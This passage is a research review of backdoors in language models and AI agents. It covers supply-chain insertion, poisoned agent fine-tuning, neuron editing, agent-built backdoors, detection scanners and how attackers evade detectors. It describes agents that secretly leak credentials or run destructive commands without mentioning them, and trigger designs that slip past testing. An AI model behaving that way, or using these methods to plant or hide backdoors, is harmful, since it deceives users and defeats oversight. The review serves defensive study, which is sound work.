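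Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, ran into the same problem when they tried to switch off backdoors without any training. They tested steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a direction based on earlier research into detecting such backdoors worked no better than steering along a random one. No single vector disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models, and multiple-choice tests could miss the harm to their written answers. A direction calculated from the trigger did better, but a defender who knows the trigger can instead train the model to ignore it, which stopped the harmful action almost completely in all 40 of Huang and colleagues' runs.

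## Backdoors added after pretraining

Adding a backdoor after pretraining is much easier than adding one by poisoning web pages. An attacker who poisons web pages has to write the poison before training starts and can't check whether it worked. After pretraining, fewer stages of training remain that could weaken the backdoor, and anyone who has the weights can test the trigger before passing the model on.

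### How a model reaches its users

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that many users download a modified version of a model, rather than the developer's original release, from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a particular job. Quantisation compresses it by storing each weight with less precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by adding together what each fine-tune changed. A single model can go through all three. For example, one person fine-tunes a release for coding, another merges the result with a model for conversation, and a third compresses the merged model and uploads it under a new name.

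| Link in the chain | Who handles the weights | How a backdoor could enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original release | The developer's staff | An insider alters the file before the developer signs it |
| Fine-tune | A firm or a hobbyist | The publisher trains it in, or a data supplier does so without the publisher's knowledge |
| Merge | Often someone who trained none of the models | One of the ingredients already has it |
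| Compressed version | A volunteer or a hosting company | The publisher edits the weights while converting them |
| Deployment | The user's own administrators or a cloud provider | Someone with access to the server replaces the file |

A backdoor added to one model carries over to every model later built from it, unless a later change happens to damage it. Checking the original developer's fingerprint is little help here. Fine-tuning, merging and compression all change the weights, so the user's copy can't match that fingerprint even if everyone was honest. The copy can match only the fingerprint from its last publisher, who may never have examined the models that went into it.

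As a test in 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, according to Zeng and colleagues. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks.

A backdoor that makes an agent take harmful actions can do more damage than one that makes a model state a falsehood. Popular agent programs such as OpenClaw let users choose any checkpoint and give it access to their files and credentials. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users tend to supervise agents less over time. A user may approve each command at first, but after weeks of correct results they switch to automatic approval and read only the agent's summary.

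### Three routes into an agent's fine-tuning

Boisvert and colleagues compared three attackers: one who supplies training examples, one who tampers with the places where a developer collects its own examples, and one who publishes an altered base model. They used two benchmarks: τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests by calling tools such as an order database, and WebArena, in which it completes tasks on websites. In both, the payload sent private information to the attacker's server. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion weights.

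| Route | Poison, customer service | Success | Poison, websites | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying examples | 100 added to 4,000 clean examples | 97.1% | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Tampering with the collection environment | 200 of 4,000 examples | 100% | 1,242 of about 54,000 examples | 91.7% |
| Publishing an altered base model | Half as many poisoned examples as training data, then clean fine-tuning | Over 90% | A quarter, then clean fine-tuning | 100% |

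A data supplier needs only a small number of poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced the payload in 1.0% of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97.1%. The exact position of that jump is uncertain, since Pallakonda and colleagues' results near their own threshold varied widely with the random seed. On websites, 225 examples were the fewest that had any effect.

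The wording of the trigger mattered. With 5% of the website examples poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary page text worked 98.2% of the time, while one of similar length made of random-looking identifiers worked 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues also found that an ordinary file path worked better as a trigger than a rare string. Model size mattered only for the smallest model. With 200 poisoned customer-service examples, the attack worked 47.0% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and 99.7% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

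The attacker who tampers with the environment targets the teacher model whose recorded actions will train the student. The attacker uses prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it as information but follow it as an instruction. In the website test, other models labelled the recordings and judged their quality, and more than a thousand poisoned recordings passed these checks.

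The trigger in this route was the planted instruction itself, so part of the result is ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues found that the student models obeyed the same instruction 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on websites before the poisoned fine-tuning, and 100% and 91.7% afterwards. The training made a large difference, but the attacker ended up with an agent that is unusually obedient to one planted instruction. This backdoor is less stealthy than one that responds to innocent text, because a defender can look for instructions in web pages. Even so, the best of the four safety models the researchers tried as filters caught only 69.3% of the poisoned website recordings, which would have left nearly 400 in the data.

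The altered base models matter most to a firm that downloads a checkpoint. The customer-service model learned its backdoor on shop tasks. Boisvert and colleagues then fine-tuned it on up to 5,000 clean examples of airline bookings and general tool use, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on airline tasks. For website tasks, they fine-tuned on the original dataset without the poisoned examples, and the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%. The models were very heavily poisoned, so the experiment doesn't show how well a backdoor would last if less of the training data were poisoned. But a publisher who controls all the training data has no reason to poison less of it.

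Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, study the same kind of inheritance in software-engineering agents. They report that a backdoor may be more likely to survive a developer's fine-tuning if it is strong to begin with and if its gradients are compatible with those of the clean training. Their method uses both factors to strengthen a backdoored model before its release.

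Firms also have a reason to adopt these models, because they can perform better after fine-tuning. The customer-service agent whose examples came from the tampered environment completed 43.8% of its tasks, up from 22.6% before fine-tuning. It also learned from the other 95% of its training data, which was good.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they run commands on a programmer's machine. Microsoft's security researchers warned about them in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code on the victim's computer. Three of the same researchers also worked on the detailed experiment described in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026).

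Syros and colleagues backdoored two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights. Depending on the version, the trigger made the agent delete its working files, install something that reported the user's commands to the attacker, or open the machine to a remote connection. They tested the agents on tasks like those in the training data and on five well-known open-source projects the models hadn't been trained on.

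When a quarter of the training examples were poisoned, the backdoors worked 86–100% of the time on familiar tasks but only 33–63% of the time on unfamiliar projects. Poisoning half of the examples raised the success rate on unfamiliar projects to 84–95%. The one payload tested with 10% or less poison never worked on an unfamiliar project. This helps explain why Boisvert and colleagues needed so little poison, since they tested their first two attackers' backdoors on tasks much like the training tasks. A supplier who provides a small part of a dataset might therefore plant a backdoor that works in the developer's tests but rarely in actual use. A checkpoint's publisher can avoid this problem by poisoning half the data.

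The backdoor also depended on the reasoning that these models write out before they act. The poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger and the payload. Without those sentences, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. This is a weakness in the attack, because someone who reads the agent's reasoning might see what it is about to do.

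Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work, so Syros and colleagues added a short round of reinforcement learning to restore their performance. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks and the success rate of one backdoor on unfamiliar projects.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion weights | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | None |
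| | After poisoning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| | After 12 repair steps | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | None |
| | After poisoning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| | After 22 repair steps | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller model recovered and even beat the original on one benchmark, though the comparison somewhat favors the smaller model because the original didn't get the extra reinforcement learning. The larger model barely recovered on these averages, mainly because it ran out of time on more tasks. It comes close to the original or beats it if timed-out runs are excluded, but a user would still notice that it often fails to finish.

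The repair training left the backdoors almost intact. Boisvert and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning but had predicted that reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks would not remove a backdoor from an agent that still completes them. The result agrees with their prediction, though a dozen or two steps is a small test of it.

A backdoor can also depend on the harness, the program that gives an agent its tools and carries out its commands. Syros and colleagues trained backdoors into models using examples from Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The backdoors worked 97.0% and 91.0% of the time in Claude Code, 74.0% and 77.0% in another harness called Pi, and 37.3% and 63.0% in OpenAI's Codex. Versions that required both the trigger and a particular Claude Code tool worked 62.8% and 95.0% of the time when the tool was available and never when it was missing. A hub that tested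 such a model in its own harness, without that tool, could try the correct trigger and still miss the backdoor.

### A payload that the agent doesn't mention

Users who no longer approve each command may still read the agent's reports of what it has done. Pallakonda and colleagues built *SilentCall* to test whether these reports protect users. Their credential-leaking models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, sent out the credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and none of the replies mentioned the leak. The models usually also issued the command the user had asked for.

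Each poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with an extra command inserted and the original reply left unchanged, so the reply didn't mention the command. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its answers when shown the same command and its result. The models therefore learned from these examples not to mention the upload, without being explicitly trained to lie or rewarded for silence.

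The trigger in these experiments was the year in the system date. Unlike with a rare phrase, the share of requests that contain this trigger (*q* in the earlier discussion of random testing) is zero before the chosen year and one from then on. A firm could use the agent for months without a failure and then leak credentials on nearly every request from New Year's Day, with no further action by the attacker. Testers could expose this particular trigger by setting a false date, but they would have to think of doing so.

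The poisoning was hard to detect from benchmark scores. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-weight models' average scores ranged from 0.1 points below the original's to 0.6 points above it. The 4-billion-weight models dropped by about 6 points, which a careful buyer might notice but would probably blame on the fine-tuning.

### Editing a handful of neurons

All the attacks so far teach the model through examples. An attacker who has the weights can also change them directly. Lazarus, a method from Zeng and colleagues, does this by rewriting a few neurons, the small units that make up an MLP layer. It picks neurons that contribute almost nothing on ordinary text, which large models contain, and changes them so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears and then push the model towards the words of the payload.

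Changing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer was enough to add a backdoor to Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion weights that works in a command line. The rest of the model stayed unchanged. The researchers fitted the changes to recorded agent sessions, some with the trigger and some without.

| Model | Neurons changed | Sessions used | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
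| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Zeng and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B and a third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, are equally vulnerable. That seems too strong for Qwen, where the success rate was only 51.0% with the same few sessions. Additional sessions raised the success rate on Qwen, while on the smaller model they mostly reduced the side effects on ordinary output.

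The payload never appeared in sessions without the trigger. The small model was tested on 2,169 such sessions, so by the 3/*n* rule the payload's true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, which is low enough that most people wouldn't notice it.

The edited Qwen models also kept most of their ability. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the original solved 61.7% on a single attempt and the two edited versions solved 57.5–60.4%. On a second set, the original solved 65.8% and the edited versions 65.4–65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be chance, but the drop in both versions is a reason to suspect that the editing slightly reduced their ability.

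The success rates need more caution than the benchmark scores. They measure how often the model predicts the payload at the right point in a recorded session, not how often an agent working freely carries it out. The table's figures are for a harmless payload, a command that prints a message. When the researchers switched to a command that deletes a folder and required it in the exact format of a particular harness, Qwen's rate was 74.8% and 26.2% in two formats that the edit had covered, and 40.0% in one that it had not.

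Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data, as many firms do, may not remove the backdoor. Training adjusts a neuron in proportion to its effect on the training examples, and the edited neurons have almost no effect on clean ones. This is only an inference from how training works. A defender could instead delete neurons that stay inactive on ordinary text, a method that dates from 2018. Zeng and colleagues consider their edited neurons natural candidates for deletion, but note that a given deletion rule is not guaranteed to remove the payload.

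### Backdoors made by AI agents

Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea of Lazarus to an AI system, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which found it in February 2026. They call the discovery autonomous but also describe a "targeted use" of the tool, so a person had probably directed it to this kind of problem. The researchers then spent months working out the theory, testing other models and building defences.

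By November, newer models could do much more of the work. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to backdoor vision-language models, which take images as well as text. As in Takehi and colleagues' work, the agents used weight-space programming, in which an AI model reads and edits another model's weights. The agents could inspect a model, run it and change its weights, but their instructions prohibited any training. The agents also designed the trigger, a pattern in the image too faint for people to see.

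One set of tests backdoored three models that screen images for unsafe content, so that any image with the trigger would pass as safe. This worked on 93–100% of the images that the edited models otherwise flagged, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points. The other set backdoored two models that read text in images, so that they would answer with a fixed string whatever the document contained. This worked 78–100% of the time. The success rate was lowest on long, narrow shop receipts, where the models often garbled the string but never gave the correct answer.

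Each completed edit of the screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours and changed at most 0.023% of the weights. Every run cost less than $30 in AI agent fees. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs. The researchers had described the task to the agents as harmless weight editing, which may be why the filters didn't stop the others.

Dabholkar and colleagues gave their agent a step-by-step method, special tools and a server that scored each attempt. They conclude that someone can plant a backdoor simply by asking an agent to do it, but this understates their contribution, because somebody without their background might not have built these. However, the setup only has to be built once. The largest model they edited had 4.3 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on a much larger one.

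They also tested compressing the edited models, which often happens later in the supply chain. One screening backdoor still worked every time at both levels of compression they tried, and one of the text-reading backdoors worked 96% of the time at the stronger level. In most other cases, the compressed model stopped working properly even on clean images. The researchers conclude that compression either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model, but in one case at the stronger level, the backdoor disappeared while the model still agreed with a compressed copy of the original on 98% of clean images. Each of these tests used only 50 samples.

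### What direct editing changes

Poisoning a training set requires patience and either a lot of published text or access to someone's data supply. Syros and colleagues' attack needed one high-end processor for the fine-tuning, four for the repair, and people who could run both stages. The researchers expect such barriers to fall as coding tools improve. Direct editing has already lowered them, since the attacker needs a copy of the weights, a machine that can run the model and perhaps a few dozen recorded sessions, and an AI agent can supply much of the expertise.

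Researchers have edited backdoors into networks by hand for years, mostly into image classifiers, and into language models since at least 2024. Recent work shows how small the edit can be and how little a person may have to understand about it. AI agents may help defenders in the same way, since these edits leave unusual patterns in the weights that a purpose-built detector can often find.

For companies that keep their weights private, the main risk comes from their own staff. To poison training, an employee has to get material past whoever reviews the data and then wait for the training run. An employee with write access to the finished weights can edit the file directly. The company's training records would still be accurate, so they wouldn't reveal the edit. If the edit comes after the safety tests, the company will deploy a different model from the one it tested. Comparing the fingerprints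 of the tested and deployed files would reveal this, unless the same employee can also change the recorded fingerprint.

These are all laboratory demonstrations in which the researchers chose the triggers, planted the backdoors and ran the tests themselves. The results don't measure how many models on public hubs contain similar backdoors. Nobody had observed an attack using Lazarus when the Korean news report *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026) covered it in November.

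Criminals can steal the credentials of people who build agents more simply than by backdooring model weights. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, contained a program that ran as soon as Python started and stole access tokens for Azure and other services. That attack altered ordinary code, which security firms know how to inspect. Few people examine weights, and a backdoored model behaves like any other until its trigger appears, so the lack of known cases involving weights is less reassuring than it would be for code.

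## Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A firm that downloads a model can start by scanning the files for ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide code in a model file that runs as soon as someone loads the model, and existing security tools look for such code. They can't recognise a backdoor in the weights, because it changes their numerical values without adding code.

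Researchers have built other detectors for backdoors in model weights. Some need only the model files or only the model's answers. Others need a clean model for comparison or some idea of what the attacker wants.

### With only the model files

Nobody can try every possible trigger, so a detector has to narrow the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that gets a suspect model to leak its poisoned training examples. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps.

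1. It gives the model nothing except the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it write. A model trained on conversations tends to continue with something like one of them. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps short runs of characters that at least a third of that group share, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings.
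3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores how far the model then behaves like one whose backdoor has fired.
4. It takes the ten best pieces and compares the model's answers with and without each of them. If any piece changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over the questions:

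score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-likelihood

A low score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger, and γ, δ and ζ weight the signals. Attention measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other and the question's tokens attend little to them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and it falls when the model is about to produce a fixed payload. The log-likelihood is that of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, which becomes improbable if the candidate causes a different response.

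Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Models | Payload | Backdoors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | A fixed hostile sentence | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | A fixed hostile sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | A fixed hostile sentence | 12 of 12 |
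| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | A fixed hostile sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | A fixed hostile sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | A fixed hostile sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to output a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the third ranked it outside the top ten. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often works. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still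 more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These are good results for a method that needs so little, but they are less broad than the number of models suggests. The 41 models with the fixed sentence all had the same trigger and payload, so they are far from 41 independent tests. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate, the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags. By the formula used earlier for 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could be as high as 20.6% even with no false alarms in 13 models.

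Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload, but this is true only of the first three steps. In the fourth, they used one measure to detect the fixed sentence and a code-security checker to detect insecure code, so a firm still has to choose a measure that would detect whatever the attacker planted.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, sampled one of their own backdoored models in a similar way and got one relevant output in 512. A backdoor edited directly into a few neurons probably leaks nothing, because the model never trained on poisoned examples.

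Edited neurons can be detected in a different way, because the edit changes a few groups of weights a lot, while fine-tuning and compression change most of the weights a little. Zeng and colleagues, who devised that attack, had an AI agent build a detector that needs no clean model for comparison. In their test, it flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 26%.

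### What an alarm is worth

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the edited-neuron threat as one that frontier AI agents can detect. Whether a model hub could act on the alarms depends on how rare altered models are. Let π be the share of models that attackers have altered, *r* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* its false-positive rate. Then

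P(altered, given a flag) = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Nobody knows π, the share of models that have been altered. Suppose it is one in 1,000 and the hub scans a million models. The detector flags 914 of the 1,000 altered models, along with 96,903 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only about one in 107 flagged models is altered. The hub can't delete some 97,000 clean models to remove 914 altered ones, and examining every flagged model would take a great deal of labour.

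A pass is more useful because it lowers the chance that a model is altered from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. But this applies only to the one kind of edit that the detector looks for.

Half of the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate were about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate. To show that a detector's rate is that low, its developers would need to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

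The hub could run a second detector on the flagged models. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 8% of the models that both flagged would be altered. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, since both detectors may flag an unusual fine-tune that has no backdoor. A recovered trigger is much better evidence than a second score, because anyone can put the trigger in a prompt and watch what the model does. This is the main reason to prefer a scanner that recovers triggers, like Bullwinkel and colleagues', over one that only reports whether a model is suspect.

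Scanners can raise false alarms for mundane reasons. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that labelled clean models "suspicious" because it had found anomalies in them, although it hadn't connected these to any harmful action. An earlier version flagged a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Developers can loosen the rules that trigger such alarms, but the scanner may then miss real backdoors.

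### With a clean model for comparison

The publisher of a fine-tuned model often names the public base model it started from. A firm can then subtract the base model's weights from those of the suspect model to get exactly what fine-tuning changed. Most of these changes are legitimate, so the problem is to identify any that create a backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. If a model has learned to watch for a token, the matrices that read that token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the change in such a matrix, and *x*(*k*) the vector that represents token *k* at that layer of the base model. The size of the effect is

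*e*(*k*) = ‖ΔW *x*(*k*)‖

Ranking tokens by *e*(*k*) alone is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects much the same tokens. The values from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses a handful of clean fine-tunes to find the usual mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for each token, and ranks tokens by

*z*(*k*) = (*e*(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

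On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A related test flagged none of six clean models. The backdoor was simple: it made the model agree with users' wrong guesses about capital cities. There is reason to doubt that the method would work as well on larger models. Khilar cites other detectors that read only weights and separated clean from poisoned files perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but had an AUC of 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned file above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

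Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods that look mainly for the payload. They put five backdoors into Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights. One made the model mention whales after a certain string, and another made it take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. They trained one of the five in two ways and made a second, harder-to-detect version of each model, for 12 settings in all.

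Their best method finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the matrices that produce each layer's output. It then estimates which words each direction makes more likely in the model's output. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor, such as "whale", was among the first ten. But the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor would not, and would have to notice that a word like "whale" was out of place in one of 16 ranked lists for every layer. An AI model could help read the lists.

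Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for triggers, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. Evidence that a model learned to recognize a phrase during fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the phrase changes the model's behavior. Khilar guarded against this mistake by training decoy phrases with honest answers alongside each trigger. Most published comparisons have no such check.

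If the base model isn't available, a firm can use another clean model. In Haselhorst and colleagues' method, the firm takes a public model that it trusts, possibly from another family, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting copy imitates the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because none of those prompts sets it off. The firm then runs both models on new prompts and measures the gap between them:

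gap = sum over layers of (1 − cos(*a*, *b*))

where *a* and *b* are the two models' activations at that layer. A large gap means the suspect is doing something that the copy never learned.

The gap also grows for prompts that merely resemble the trigger. One test backdoor fired when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ran 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with some fictional series scored 2.74 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor would know from the two results where to look for it.

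The method gave a signal on all eight backdoored models the researchers tried, which had 7 to 9 billion weights. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups come first, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, while random orders averaged 0.16 to 0.31. Some of this success came from the researchers deliberately including a few groups close to the triggers in the test set. The method offers little help in finding a trigger that is a random string, because such a string has no related subjects. It also can't show whether a model is backdoored, because about 26 of 518 groups would pass the 5% threshold by chance in a clean model. Someone therefore has to investigate the top of the list by hand.

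### With some idea of the bad behaviour

An auditor may suspect that a model has a particular harmful behaviour, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, but not know what triggers it. *ToxScreen* tests this situation with about 800 backdoored models. The simplest approach was to try about 24,000 single tokens on about 150 prompts each and count how often the suspected behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor.

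That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. It shows that a trigger stands out once someone tries it, but there are far too many longer triggers to try them all. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They found strings that defeat a model's safety training in general, which work on clean models too. In one model, it meant nothing that the trigger ranked first, because 97% of random tokens also produced the bad behaviour.

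When a backdoor's trigger is a situation rather than a specific string, the possible triggers are harder to list, but testers may be more likely to set one off. In one *ToxScreen* model, a backdoor tied to Joe Biden also fired on the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it, which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses rewards to train the poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger.

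Other methods detect a backdoor when its trigger appears in a prompt. One uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-known example, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024. They fitted probes without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the probes distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones in the *Sleeper Agents* models with an AUC above 0.99.

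This is one of the most encouraging results on backdoors, but a probe classifies prompts, not models. It can't help a firm decide whether to install a model, because the firm has no triggered prompt to test. If the firm keeps the probe running, it could raise an alarm during an attack, but the firm still wouldn't know how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but removing a feature that detects the trigger didn't necessarily stop the language switch.

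### With only the answers

A customer who uses a model through an online service can't inspect its weights or activations. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor for this case. The monitor measures how much the meaning of each answer differs from a set of safe answers, and regularly sends the model control questions with known answers. In a test on one backdoored model, it was 92.5% accurate and raised no false alarms.

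All of its mistakes were therefore missed attacks. If half the tests contained the trigger, it missed 15% of the attacks. A monitor like this should do best when the payload changes the whole answer. One wrong server address in a page of good code would barely change the answer's meaning, and a command that the agent never mentions in its answer wouldn't change it at all.

### Attackers who know the detector

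Most of these tests used backdoors that researchers built without trying to hide them. A real attacker can download a published detector, run it on their own model and keep adjusting the model until it passes. In two of the studies, the researchers tried this against their own methods.

| Detector | Attacker's approach | Detection before | Detection after | Effect on the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
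| Khilar's | Keep the backdoor out of the layers that the detector reads, and disguise those layers | 14 of 14 triggers found in ordinary backdoors | 0 of 16 | None when the disguise was random noise |
| Khilar's | Penalise the detector's own score during training | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | None, still works 100% of the time |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' | Pull the suspect's activations towards those of the clean model | Harry Potter group ranked 1st of 518 | 31st | Works 48% of the time, down from 100% |
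| Haselhorst and colleagues' | The same, five times as strongly | 1st of 518 | 86th | Works 13% of the time |

Khilar's detector went from perfect to useless when models were trained against its score, and the attacker sacrificed nothing. In those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place that the detector reads, so a better way of combining the evidence might recover the trigger, though an attacker could then train against that method too.

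Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide from their method without sacrificing the backdoor, though they call this a hypothesis that needs wider testing. Their results seem less reassuring. The telltale group ranked 31st, just below their threshold, and the backdoor worked 48% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who gets several tries. It also fired on 8% of similar prompts that should not have triggered it, which might give it away in ordinary use.

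*ToxScreen* reports a similar experiment that trained backdoored models to match the clean model on ordinary prompts. Backdoors that turned the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined. The success rate of backdoors that suppressed refusals fell from about 39% to 9%. How much hiding a backdoor weakens it evidently depends on the backdoor.

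Petrowitsch and colleagues found that different detectors fail against different ways of hiding a backdoor. When they trained a model to show no trace of its backdoor on ordinary text, methods that compare outputs or activations mostly failed to detect it, while their best weight-based method was largely unaffected. Reordering a model's internal units hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods without changing the model's behaviour. No single method withstood both techniques. A defender should therefore run both kinds of method, although an attacker can also combine both techniques.

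A published detection rate is best read as the rate against attackers who don't know the detection method. It is still useful because many attackers won't make the effort to evade detection, and because defenders can use methods newer than the attack, as they can with poisoned web pages.

Tools for looking inside models can also carry backdoors. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a short list of active features, many of which match recognisable concepts, then uses a decoder to convert the list back into activations. Some people leave one inside a running model to control its behaviour. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only the decoder. In tests on three language models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, the altered autoencoder made the model add an unrequested line to its code, even though the model's own weights were unchanged.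 In one version, whether the model added the line depended on a year in the prompt.

The list of features stays the same for any given activation, so an analyst who reads only the list would see nothing wrong. The attack works only when the tool's output goes back into the model. Running the tool on recorded activations avoids this attack, though other kinds of tampering could still mislead the analyst. AI agents that audit weights raise the same concern, because anyone who relies on their verdict is also trusting the agents' own weights.

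### What people have found in released models

Haselhorst and colleagues also ran their method on two ordinary Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, each with 7 billion weights. Prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China scored 5.01 standard deviations above the average for Qwen2.5, but only 0.85 for DeepSeek. A similar comparison using Meta's Llama 2 showed no such peak. Post-training had apparently changed how Qwen2.5 handles these subjects, but the researchers stress that this doesn't show that anyone planted a hidden behaviour on purpose. Both signals were much weaker than those from the deliberately backdoored models.

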